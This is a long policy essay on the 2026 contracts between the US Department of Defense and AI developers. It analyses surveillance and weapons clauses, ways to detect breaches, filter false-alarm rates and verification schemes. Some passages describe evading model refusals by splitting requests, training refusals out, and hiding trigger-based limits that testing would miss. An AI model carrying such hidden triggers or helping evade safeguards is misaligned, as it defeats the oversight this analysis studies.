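### Close reading

The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract makes a breach depend on the Department's purpose. If an analyst searches a foreign suspect's messages and picks up those of a hundred Americans, the Department can argue that it never intended to watch them. As The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* explains, intelligence agencies call this "incidental collection" and have long held that it is legal. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of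 jail free card". James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, used a similar qualifier in March 2013. Asked by a senator whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans, he denied it and, when pressed, added "Not wittingly". Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed a few months later proved otherwise.

But the Department has a good reason to want a word like this. Foreign intelligence contains many Americans' names, and a ban that ignored purpose would put the Department in breach whenever a foreign diplomat emailed an American. Anthropic's limit addressed the same problem with the word "mass", which made a breach depend on scale. A log of prompts would rarely show purpose but could show scale, though the parties would still have to agree on what number counts as "mass".

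The phrase "Consistent with applicable laws", which opens the March addition, may mean only that the ban agrees with the law. It could also limit the ban, so that the Department must avoid domestic surveillance only as far as the law already requires. On the second reading the sentence adds nothing, because the government regards its surveillance programmes as lawful.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, read the March text as a hostile government lawyer might, and *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), reproduces his reasoning. Carson co-founded a political group that takes some of its money from Anthropic, but his reasoning is easy to check. The clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications, so on this argument analyzing purchased location data is not surveillance.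 "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest something that persists, so a single query for everybody who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be neither. The hostile lawyer would also point to the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", which may be weaker than a plain "this limitation prohibits".

This lawyer would have trouble explaining the reference to commercially acquired information. If using bought data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the reference would have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make words redundant. The reference also suggests that the clause does more than repeat the law, since the government may legally buy such data now. Carson himself thought the addition improved on current law if the Department carried it out in good faith. On paper, then, the addition was a substantive concession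 on the prolonged watching of individual Americans with bought data, but it conceded much less on one-off searches.

Anthropic had met a similar problem in its own talks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic complained in February that the Department's compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, identifies the phrase at issue as "as appropriate". The Department would have promised to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system, as appropriate. This phrase would have kept the safeguards in the contract but let the Department decide when they applied. If the Department decided that an off switch was inappropriate because an enemy might use it, which could be a sensible military judgement, it could remove the switch without breaking its promise.

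Google's "should not be used for" seems weaker than anything in OpenAI's text. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the phrase means a use is unwelcome but doesn't make it a breach. A drafter who wanted an obligation would normally write "shall not", as OpenAI and the Department did in March. The condition about human oversight weakens the sentence further. Amos Toh of New York University's Brennan Center noted that "appropriate" oversight need not involve a person after a target is identified and before the order to fire. The condition may also apply to both items in the list, in which case mass surveillance of Americans would be acceptable with appropriate human oversight.

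### Who may say no

The contract denies Google any right to "control or veto" the Department's decisions, so the Department has the final say. The clause covers only lawful decisions, and it does not oblige Google to sell the Department its next model. But in a dispute the Department will maintain that its operation was lawful, and Google has agreed that it cannot stop a lawful operation. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios.

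Hegseth cared most about suppliers having veto power over the Department. At the meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Three days later he accused Anthropic of trying to seize that power.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic asked for a veto. Michael said in a court declaration that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders wanted the Department to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. In Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, people familiar with the administration's view similarly said that Amodei had suggested officials check with the company during a missile attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft had allowed missile defence. The California court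 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

Whichever account is right, exceptions are hard to write. Listing them in the contract in advance keeps the company out of the operation, but granting them on request means an executive has to approve each one, possibly while missiles are in the air, and no military would accept that. A developer that offers case-by-case flexibility may believe it is softening its limit, but it is also asking for a larger role in military decisions. Michael did not want exceptions listed in advance either. The Next Web (2026) describes emails in the court record in which he called the guardrails "just not workable" and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

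### Does OpenAI's contract fix today's law?

OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes cannot widen what the Department may do with its models. That would be a substantive restriction, because if Congress relaxed the surveillance statute, the Department could lawfully do things with a rival's model that it could not do with OpenAI's.

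The published text gives this claim little support. It dates only one authority, Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, with the note "dtd 25 January 2023". The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names and do not specify a version. The text calls the other Department directives "applicable", which would normally mean whichever are in force at the time. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes the same difference between dated and undated references in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. She adds that whether the claim holds depends on wording OpenAI has not published, such as a clause adopting these authorities as in effect on a particular date.

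The one date appears in the sentence that requires testing before deployment. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. On the published wording, the Department might have to keep testing weapons to the 2023 standard while remaining free to rewrite its policy on when a human must control them.

Policies of this kind can change quickly. In the January memorandum, Hegseth also ordered Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive non-statutory requirements, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. There is no sign that the board has waived or changed the directive, but officials who can waive a policy can also decide whether the promises that depend on it still hold.

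Almost every legal opinion Thezvi saw rejected OpenAI's reading. He could see a case for it on the dated directive, but he considered the directive little practical barrier anyway. OpenAI may still be right about the full contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would clear the matter up.

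### Restriction without restrictive wording

So far, the concessions have been smaller than the wording suggests. The reverse also happens, when a state refuses to sign a restriction but accepts an arrangement that restricts it in practice.

Tillipman (2026) reads OpenAI's published clauses as giving the company no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use. She thinks its leverage may come instead from its control over how the models run. OpenAI says it runs the models in the cloud and does not provide copies for use on drones or other devices in the field. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the trained refusals, filters and monitoring software that run with a model, and has engineers with security clearances working on the deployment. If a filter blocks an analyst's lawful request to merge a million people's location records, the analyst does not get the result, and OpenAI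 does not have to prove a breach or argue about the meaning of "surveillance". In the article's abstract, Tillipman concludes that this control may constrain the Department more than the express limits Anthropic wanted. The Department had objected to a private company constraining the military, yet it seems to have accepted constraints that OpenAI can tighten on its own.

OpenAI claimed that its contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's. This is plausible as far as visibility goes. It was undisputed before the California court that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and that its monitor could not intervene, although Thezvi credits Anthropic with filters that could refuse requests and engineers who could monitor queries. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that The Information published.

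Tillipman's argument depends on whether the Department can order OpenAI to remove a filter, however well the filters work. The contract allows all lawful purposes, OpenAI claims full discretion over what its filters block, and the published text does not settle which prevails when a filter blocks something lawful. Thezvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed a developer that had promised "all lawful use" could not legally build in refusals of lawful requests unless the contract provided for them. If that is correct, OpenAI could lose its discretion in the first serious disagreement.

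The documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government do not resolve this. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an amendment dated 27 February. Two other documents contain requests that OpenAI minimise refusals. The Department and OpenAI both said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. None of the papers released on Google and xAI had an oversight section, though the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks.

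A developer that used its discretion would also risk exclusion. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, in upholding Anthropic's exclusion, relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation under its terms of use. The court did not require ill intent. By that reasoning, a filter that blocked a lawful request during a battle could make OpenAI a supply-chain risk too. OpenAI's control is therefore a substantive concession by the Department, but using it may be risky for OpenAI.

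A state can have good reasons to prefer a filter to a written restriction. A filter can pass for a property of the product, while a clause that forbids a lawful use looks more like a claim to authority over the armed forces. A filter is also easier to renegotiate, since two engineers can change a threshold without either side announcing a concession.

### Why the parties trade in words

Governments and companies spend months on formal concessions, even if these change nothing that a party can do, partly because both have to explain the deal to other people. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, had declared that the Department would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, so the Department could hardly sign a list of lawful things it would not do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could hardly sign a contract without red lines after telling the public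 that he shared Anthropic's concerns. He announced that the Department "agrees with these principles, reflects them in law and policy", and that the parties had put them into the agreement. Each side could present that as its own position. After the March addition, a Pentagon official told Axios it showed that the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

Another reason is precedent. The Department was buying from several developers, and an exception for one would have been the starting point for the next negotiation. OpenAI asked the Department to offer the same terms to every developer. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms like Google's. A similar phrase was spreading to civilian agencies. According to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026), the General Services Administration, which buys for much of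 the government, proposed a clause under which contractors would grant an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose during the contract. A state in this position may lose less by giving one developer real control in a secret annex than by giving it a harmless sentence that every other supplier can read.

Wording can also set a limit that both sides will recognise. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed why the armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Everyone understood "no gas" without negotiation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and each side would have suspected the other of cheating. Clear limits work without a judge because each side can tell when the other has crossed one. In the repeated game, they raise q and lower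 f.

By this measure, the best terms that OpenAI announced are those with a yes-or-no test, such as whether it hands over a copy of the model or whether an NSA analyst has an account. Unfortunately, the exclusion of the NSA appears only in OpenAI's statement that the Department "affirmed" it, not in the published clauses, and Carson doubted that the contract contained it. A clear term can also concede nothing if it bans only what nobody wanted to do. Anthropic thought the ban on copies in the field unimportant, according to thezvi, because a model used for weapons would run in the cloud anyway.

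The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered a less flattering explanation in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), a study of how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law. The law was vague about what employers had to do and was weakly enforced, so employers created visible signs of compliance, such as written rules and special offices, which helped them look lawful while leaving managers much freedom. The contracts with the Department are open to the same suspicion, because their key terms are vague, outsiders cannot check them, and a phrase such as "well-established safety and oversight protocols" reassures the reader without naming a protocol. But Edelman thought such structures could gain substance, because the people who staffed the new offices gained a say in what compliance meant, and some of them took it seriously.

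### Whether formal words matter anyway

The best argument for formal wording is that it can influence people inside the Department. Most officials follow written rules most of the time. An analyst who has never heard of the dispute may still drop a search because the system's instructions forbid it, and the lawyers who wrote those instructions will have read the contract. A breach is also non-verifiable only to outsiders, because the Department's own lawyers, supervisors and auditors could see many of the prompts that Anthropic could not.

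Tillipman explains that a contract clause that only repeats the law can still change the remedy. OpenAI could not normally sue over the government's violation of a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights. If the contract includes the same duty, however, OpenAI can treat the violation as a breach and, by its own account, terminate the agreement. The wording may also determine whether OpenAI is entitled to run a particular filter, as thezvi argues, because a filter that enforces an agreed limit is easier to defend than one that enforces the company's opinion.

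The Department acted as if the words mattered. Two limits on things the Department said it did not intend to do led it to break with the only developer whose model ran on its classified systems. If a clause nobody could check had no effect, it would have been easier to sign it and ignore it. According to Thezvi's sources, in the last days the Department was willing to drop most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party data on Americans. If they were right, the disagreement was over what the Department would be allowed to do.

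The best reply is that everyone who would apply the clause inside the Department works for the person most able to break it. The former Pentagon official asked whether a one-star general could raise the alarm "without the Defense Secretary moving them around". The Department's lawyers would interpret the wording, and Carson's exercise suggests how far they could stretch it. Secrecy would keep anyone else from correcting their interpretation. The Department's resistance also doesn't prove that the clauses would have changed its conduct. It may have refused a limit it never expected to reach because it wanted to defend its authority and avoid a precedent. A formal promise can also do harm if it persuades a developer's staff that they no longer need to ask for anything better.

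The reply is convincing when a Secretary is determined to carry out a forbidden use and the wording is open to interpretation. It is much less convincing for the thousands of routine decisions that officials make with no stake in the outcome. If the contract does exclude the NSA, a clerk asked to create an account there can refuse without consulting a lawyer, and anyone who overrules the clerk will know that the contract forbids it. If the contract only rules out "mass surveillance", the clerk will probably ask the Department's lawyers what that means.

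## Detecting a breach inside secret systems

How often a developer would notice a breach (the detection rate q in the repeated game) depends largely on whose computers run the model. This now matters to much of the industry. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the Department announced on 1 May 2026 that eight companies had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

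### From the analyst to the model and back

Suppose an analyst wants to know which buildings near an airfield an enemy is using. She probably marks an area on a map in an intermediary's software, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, rather than writing to the model herself. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* describes Maven as using Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest". The software gathers images and reports about the area, adds its own instructions and sends everything to the model as one prompt. The model answers or refuses. The software then combines any answer with results from other tools and shows the analyst a ranked list, and an officer decides what to do about it.

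The developer's view of all this depends on where the model runs.

| Step | Developer's own cloud | Government-run classified network | Device such as a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst chooses a task | Little, perhaps an account number | Nothing | Nothing |
| Software builds the prompt | The finished prompt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model answers or refuses | The answer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Filter scores the exchange | The score, and the filter can block | Nothing; the government holds any scores | Nothing, if there is a filter at all |
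| Software turns the answer into a list | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Officer acts on the list | Nothing, short of news or a leak | Nothing, short of news or a leak | Nothing, short of news or a leak |

The cloud column is a best case. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that the Department respects the company's red lines because it runs its models in the cloud, with filters that it operates and updates. It does not say how many of the prompts its staff may read. Even with full access to the prompts and answers, OpenAI would not see the analyst's orders or the officer's decision.

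Anthropic's arrangement was the one in the middle column. iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* reported that Claude reached the classified networks through third parties. Anthropic handed over the model and then responded to feedback if the Department offered any. A breach is even harder to detect on a device, because the device may not be connected to anything and its records may be destroyed with it.

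A missile strike in Iran showed how little a supplier can learn about the use of its models inside secret systems. The strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February, the first day of American operations there, and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven, which included Claude, in the campaign. When Bloomberg asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part in the strike, he replied, "we don't know exactly how these models were used", and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. The Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

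The chief executive's statement is believable because the government did not dispute in court that Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, though he had an obvious reason to disclaim knowledge of such an event. His other remark, that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, is harder to account for. Anthropic had no information that would have let him check this, so he was presumably relying on what he knew of the military's procedures. The strike may have been a terrible mistake without breaking any promise to Anthropic. If it had broken one, Anthropic would have been no better informed, even after more than three months of worldwide attention, and most breaches would attract no attention.

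In March, Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote to developers to ask which models they had given the Department, in which computing environments, and whether they had trained or tested those models for autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance. A developer can answer these questions from its own records, but one in Anthropic's position could not have said what the Department had done with the models.

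### What each safeguard does and who can switch it off

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and because these refusals are part of the model, they work on a drone or a secret network as well as in the developer's cloud. A refusal can prevent a forbidden use, but the developer isn't notified, and the user can rephrase the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can usually train the refusals out. Anthropic does not seem to have regarded refusals as a barrier against a determined Department, since its limits were purely contractual.

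A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads prompts and answers and estimates how likely each is to be forbidden. It can block an exchange, alert someone or just record a score. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's classifiers detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, they only produced risk scores, which stayed with the government. Whoever runs the servers can switch a classifier off or improve it, and improvements matter because users learn what gets through. OpenAI can update its classifiers when it notices a new trick, but a classifier on a government network stays the same until the government accepts a new one.

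An investigator can search the logs after a leak for a pattern that no single prompt would reveal, such as ten thousand searches, each for one person. Logs don't directly prevent a breach, although an analyst who knows that somebody will read them may behave more carefully. But the network's owner keeps the logs, decides how long to store them and could stop recording altogether. A developer with a contractual right to see the logs would still have to trust that it was seeing all of them.

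Cleared staff can ask an analyst why she wants an answer, which no program can do. They already work closely with the military. The Intercept found that the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all contained an "information sharing" provision for two-way data exchange, and a researcher it interviewed described engineers as working "in lockstep" with the Department. But these agreements were for building prototypes, and Anthropic could not see any prompts on the classified networks even though it had one of the agreements. An engineer can help improve a targeting tool without learning how anyone later uses it. The state grants the clearance, decides which programmes it covers and can withdraw it. An engineer who discovered a breach might also be forbidden to tell anyone at the company who lacked the same clearance, including the executive who would have to decide whether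 the company should leave.

The state can therefore switch off all of these safeguards on its own network, though disabling refusals takes some effort. It would need the developer's cooperation, or an order the developer had to obey, to do the same in the developer's cloud. Using OpenAI's cloud improves q for this reason, though nobody outside the two parties can say by how much.

### The same analysis for different ends

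Suppose an analyst asks for a list of phones that were near a building on three successive Fridays, grouped by which owners travel together. If foreign agents meet in the building, the request is ordinary counter-intelligence. If the building is a mosque or a campaign office in Ohio, the request may be what Anthropic wanted to rule out. The prompt might contain only coordinates and a table of phone identifiers. A classifier could look up the coordinates, but foreign agents sometimes meet in mosques, and a lawful order to watch them would produce the same prompt.

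Whether a search breaches the commitment depends on the order behind it, its legal authority and what happens to the list afterwards. The agency and perhaps the intermediary have this information, but the model may never receive it. A developer could ask for each prompt to include a case number and a stated purpose. A dishonest user would then have to lie in writing, which would help a later investigation, but the developer still could not recognise the lie at the time.

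Using several suppliers makes it easier for the Department to conceal a breach. It could send the phone data to one company's model and the travel records to another's, then combine the two answers in its own software. Neither company would see anything resembling surveillance of a population. There is no public evidence that the Department has done this, and it has other good reasons for using several suppliers. However, monitoring only one company's model would not rule it out.

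Surveillance can breach the limit even when the user's purpose is innocent. Amodei told the Department during their negotiations that using Claude for surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An AI agent told to find everything relevant to a foreign suspect might follow the suspect's contacts through thousands of American accounts because it had no instruction to stop. A record of the analyst's purpose would show a lawful foreign investigation, so the breach would be visible only in a record of what the agent opened.

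The limit on autonomous weapons is similarly hard to check. Anthropic requires a human to make the final decision, but the exchange with the model would look the same whether an officer studied the answer for an hour or approved it at a glance. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, warned that AI could speed up targeting until human approval becomes a "rubber stamp". Manson and Chang report that Central Command said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. We can't tell from this rate how long anyone thought about a particular target, because many teams would have been working at once and planners may have prepared much of the list weeks earlier.

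### A filter and a million requests

Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests in a year, 100 of which are forbidden. The developer's filter catches 90% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

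Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, fewer than one in a hundred. The filter wrongly flags only a small share of the permitted requests, but there are so many permitted requests that false alarms far outnumber real ones. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag no more than about one permitted request in 11,000.

A filter that blocked everything it flagged would therefore stop 9,999 pieces of legitimate work to prevent 90 forbidden ones, which makes it easy to understand why the Department objects to filters in the middle of an operation. If the filter only raised alarms, people with the right clearances would have to read them. At five minutes each, that would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. A million requests is not many for the military. According to iTnews, it made ChatGPT available to more than three million employees on its unclassified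 network. If each sent one request a day, the same filter would raise about 30,000 false alarms daily.

Human review helps a great deal if the reviewers are good. If they confirm 90% of the real alarms and dismiss 99% of the false ones, 81 forbidden requests and about 100 innocent ones remain, so an alarm that passes review has a 45% chance of being real. That is enough to justify a conversation with the Department, but hardly enough for an accusation. These rates are generous, because reviewers would often need to know the purpose of a request and may have only its text.

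### Acting on doubtful evidence

A developer with this kind of evidence has to decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a similar decision in a cartel whose members agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that demand fell.

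In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all stop cooperating and fight a price war for a fixed period, then cooperate again. This threat deters every firm from cheating, so weak demand causes all of the price wars. The firms know this, but they still have to go through with each one, because if they began to excuse low prices, any firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

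A developer could use the same rule. Suppose the Department will not let it read prompts but agrees to report the total number of alarms each year. If the total is too high, the developer suspends service for a set number of years. With the filter described above and no human review, a state that kept its promise would produce about 10,000 alarms, and a state that made 100 forbidden requests would produce about 10,089. The total typically varies by about 100 in either direction by chance, so the developer would find it hard to tell whether the state had kept its promise.

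The earlier condition for a credible promise needs one change, since the developer now leaves only for T years. Such a suspension destroys a share s = 1 − δᵀ of what the state would lose if the developer left for good. The promise holds when

δ(q − f)s(c − p) ≥ (1 − δ + δfs)(b − c).

With the same invented values as before (c = 10, b = 13, δ = 0.8 and p = 4), the developer can choose among limits like these.

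| Suspend if alarms exceed | Chance of suspending an honest state (f) | Chance of suspending after a breach (q) | Shortest suspension that deters | Cost to an honest state, in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,231 | 1% | 8% | None is long enough | None deters |
| 10,164 | 5% | 23% | 8 years | 4 |
| 10,128 | 10% | 35% | 5 years | 6 |
| 10,045 | 33% | 67% | 6 years | 15 |

For comparison, an honest state that never suffered a false alarm would gain 30 more from the relationship than from its alternative. A developer that insists on strong evidence almost never punishes an innocent state, but it misses 92% of breaches, and the state can gain by breaking its promise. At the lowest limit, the developer catches two breaches in three but also suspends an honest state in about one year out of three, which wastes half of the relationship's value. It also needs a longer suspension than at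 the limit of 10,128, because a state that expects to be cut off so often has less to lose. If a rival is ready and p is 9, none of the four limits works.

Even these figures overstate how well the rule works, because they assume that the developer knows its filter's error rate exactly. If the true rate could be anywhere between 0.9% and 1.1%, an honest state might produce anywhere from 9,000 to 11,000 alarms, and the developer could not detect the 89 extra alarms from a breach. A war would also change what people ask, so a sudden rise in alarms would be least informative in wartime, when the developer would be most worried.

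The rule would also be awkward to carry out. If it works, then whenever the developer suspends service, it should believe that the state has kept its word. It would have to tell a general that it was withdrawing its model for five years even though it had no reason to doubt him. The Department treated one question about the Maduro raid as grounds for alarm, and would probably react much worse to a suspension based on a statistic. On a government-run network, the developer could not suspend service and could only withhold its next model.

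Better evidence helps more than a more sophisticated punishment. If reviewers with security clearance checked the alarms with the accuracy assumed earlier, they would confirm about 100 alarms a year for an honest state and about 181 for a state that made a hundred forbidden requests. Chance would change either number by only about 10. A developer that inferred a breach whenever the count exceeded 140 would therefore almost never accuse an honest state or miss one in breach, even though more than half of the confirmed alarms in a year with breaches would still be false. It would not need to prove any particular breach. A state that made only five forbidden requests would still escape detection, so a developer might detect a surveillance programme this way but is unlikely to detect a single illegal search.

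### What the state cannot see in the model

The state also depends on evidence that it cannot fully check. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable" or alter a model during an operation, and that a model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. These fears were misplaced for a static model on the Department's own networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" for such a model. To rule out a swap, the Department can record a digital fingerprint of the model's files and check the files against it later.

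Testing gives much weaker assurance against a limit that the developer trained into the model before delivery. The Department's testers use prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. If they run 10,000 prompts and find no fault, they can be about 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. A hidden limit that affected one prompt in a million would go undetected in such a test 99 times in 100. A developer could make a limit even harder to find by tying it to something testers are unlikely to include, such as the name of a particular country together with a future date.

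Nothing in the court record suggests that Anthropic did this. But a limit can also be hidden unintentionally, as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control showed on a small scale. Realistic testing is difficult even for honest models. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that developers mostly test their systems in controlled, static settings, and that these tests reveal little about how the systems behave under the time pressure and hierarchy of a military operation, or about officers who rely on them too much. The Department's tests before deployment may be closer to real use, but they still differ from combat.

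The arrangement that gives the developer the clearest view of how its model is used also gives the state the least assurance that the system won't change later. Anthropic could neither monitor Claude on the Department's own network nor change it while it was running there. OpenAI says it can monitor its cloud for forbidden uses and update its classifiers whenever it likes. An update that blocks a new surveillance technique might also block legitimate targeting work, and the Department would find out when the work stopped. The memorandum wrongly said Anthropic could change a running system, a power OpenAI largely does have. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the later deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. That may be right about the contracts, but the Department seems to have accepted more technical dependence on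 OpenAI than it had on Anthropic.

The two sides could narrow the gap by agreeing to let the Department test each update before it takes effect. This would protect the Department from surprises, but OpenAI would respond somewhat more slowly to misuse. OpenAI would also have to show the Department exactly what its filters look for, which would help anyone in the Department who wanted to get around them.

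### What researchers think states can verify

Researchers who study AI treaties have thought hard about how a distrustful party can check what happens on someone else's computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess which agreements states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They assume difficult conditions, including that militaries will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. Their answers vary widely with the kind of agreement.

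| Agreement between states | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

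Rules on computing power are easier to check than rules on use, mainly because chips are physical objects. A few companies make the most advanced ones, inspectors can count them, and cameras can show whether anyone moves them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how inspectors could then check that nobody is using known chips to train a very large model. Each data centre would keep an account of its chips' working hours, and inspectors would confirm enough of it to show that the remaining hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

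For example, a centre with 1,000 chips has 8.76 million chip-hours in a year. If a forbidden run would take 5 million and inspectors can confirm that 7 million went to permitted work, the remaining 1.76 million are too few for the run, so the inspectors do not need to know what they were used for. Now suppose that each of the million requests in the earlier example takes ten seconds on one chip. The 100 forbidden requests take about 17 minutes of chip time, which no inspector could find in an account of 8.76 million chip-hours. Somebody has to examine the contents of the requests to detect the forbidden ones.

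*Mechanisms* also proposes limiting how fast data can flow into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but it could not efficiently be used with other groups to train a large model. An inspector could verify the limit by examining the cables and equipment, without reading any code. No similar physical limit could separate lawful answers from forbidden ones, since both are short pieces of text.

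Even rules on computing power are not easy to check. Both reports predict that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres, so inspectors might have to watch far more places than the few largest ones. *Mechanisms* mentions groups of about 5,000 chips as a possible concern. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a limit that seems safe this year may be too high the next.

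Monitoring how a model is used means covering every running copy and dealing with secrets at each one. Simply sending an inspector would achieve little, because a person standing beside a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). *Mechanisms* considers it promising to confine a model's weights to one data centre and watch that centre closely. OpenAI's refusal to put models on devices in the field therefore has some value for detection, whether or not it helps prevent autonomous weapons.

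Harack and colleagues also propose a way to check secret computations without revealing them. The inspected party produces a cryptographic commitment to its data, a short string that reveals none of its contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the data. It later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together. There, programs that both have approved check the data against the rules, and only the result leaves the centre. The checks could use features that some current AI chips already have, or new equipment attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy this equipment after as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years.

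Under this scheme, the Department's servers might make a cryptographic commitment to every prompt and answer. Once a month, an agreed classifier would check them in the neutral facility, and Anthropic would learn how many it had flagged, for example 800. Anthropic would learn no secrets, and the Department could not edit the records afterwards without being caught. Anthropic would still need confidence that no request had bypassed the recording equipment, which is why the report combines commitments with inspection of all the hardware. The classifier would still raise false alarms, and encryption could not reveal a request's purpose if the prompt did not contain it.

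The same techniques would help the state check the developer. *Mechanisms* suggests running a model in a protected part of the chip, both when testers evaluate it and when people use it, so that they can confirm it is the same model without seeing its weights. It also warns that the science of evaluation is young, and that evaluators may be unable to assess many important properties even after the security problems are solved. The state would therefore not know everything a model might do, even if it knew for certain which model it had.

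The two reports differ somewhat on the value of people as a source of evidence. *Mechanisms* describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for many kinds of claim, while Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on evidence from personnel alone, because people can be unreliable and create security risks. Harack and colleagues' view seems closer to the truth for a developer dealing with the Department, since the state controls clearances and can prosecute people who disclose secrets. But only people are likely to know why somebody made a request.

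Both reports are mainly about states that deal with each other as rough equals. Each state lets inspectors in because it wants to send its own inspectors to the other's data centres. Anthropic could offer the Department no similar access in return, beyond what the Department could already get by testing the model itself. *Mechanisms* notes that many of its methods would also work within a country, but it is describing a government checking companies. A company that wants to inspect a government's data centres can only ask, because it lacks the government's power to order access.

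## What courts will enforce against the state

A developer that could prove the state used its model in a forbidden way could sue the United States for breach of contract, but it would probably win little. Courts rarely order the federal government to perform a contract. They award money for losses the supplier can prove, and a developer may lose no money when the state misuses its model. Courts gave Anthropic more help when it challenged the government's punishment, because that claim rested on the Constitution and statutes instead of the contract.

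### Suing over a broken contract

Anthropic would first have had trouble finding the right party to sue. It supplied Claude Gov through partner platforms, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those partners agreed to its usage policy. A subcontractor normally cannot sue the government over terms it agreed with the main contractor. If a government analyst had used Claude inside Palantir's software to watch Americans, Anthropic's claim might have been against Palantir, even though Palantir did not control the analyst.

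A developer with a direct contract would face the government's right to terminate for convenience. Standard federal contracts let the government end the work whenever an official decides that doing so serves the government's interest. The developer would recover its costs and a profit on the work it had done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. To get more, it would have to prove that the official acted in bad faith or abused the power, and judges presume good faith. Since *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have read this termination right into ordinary procurement contracts that omit it. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was for prototypes, and such agreements can fall outside the ordinary rules, so its own wording would matter more.

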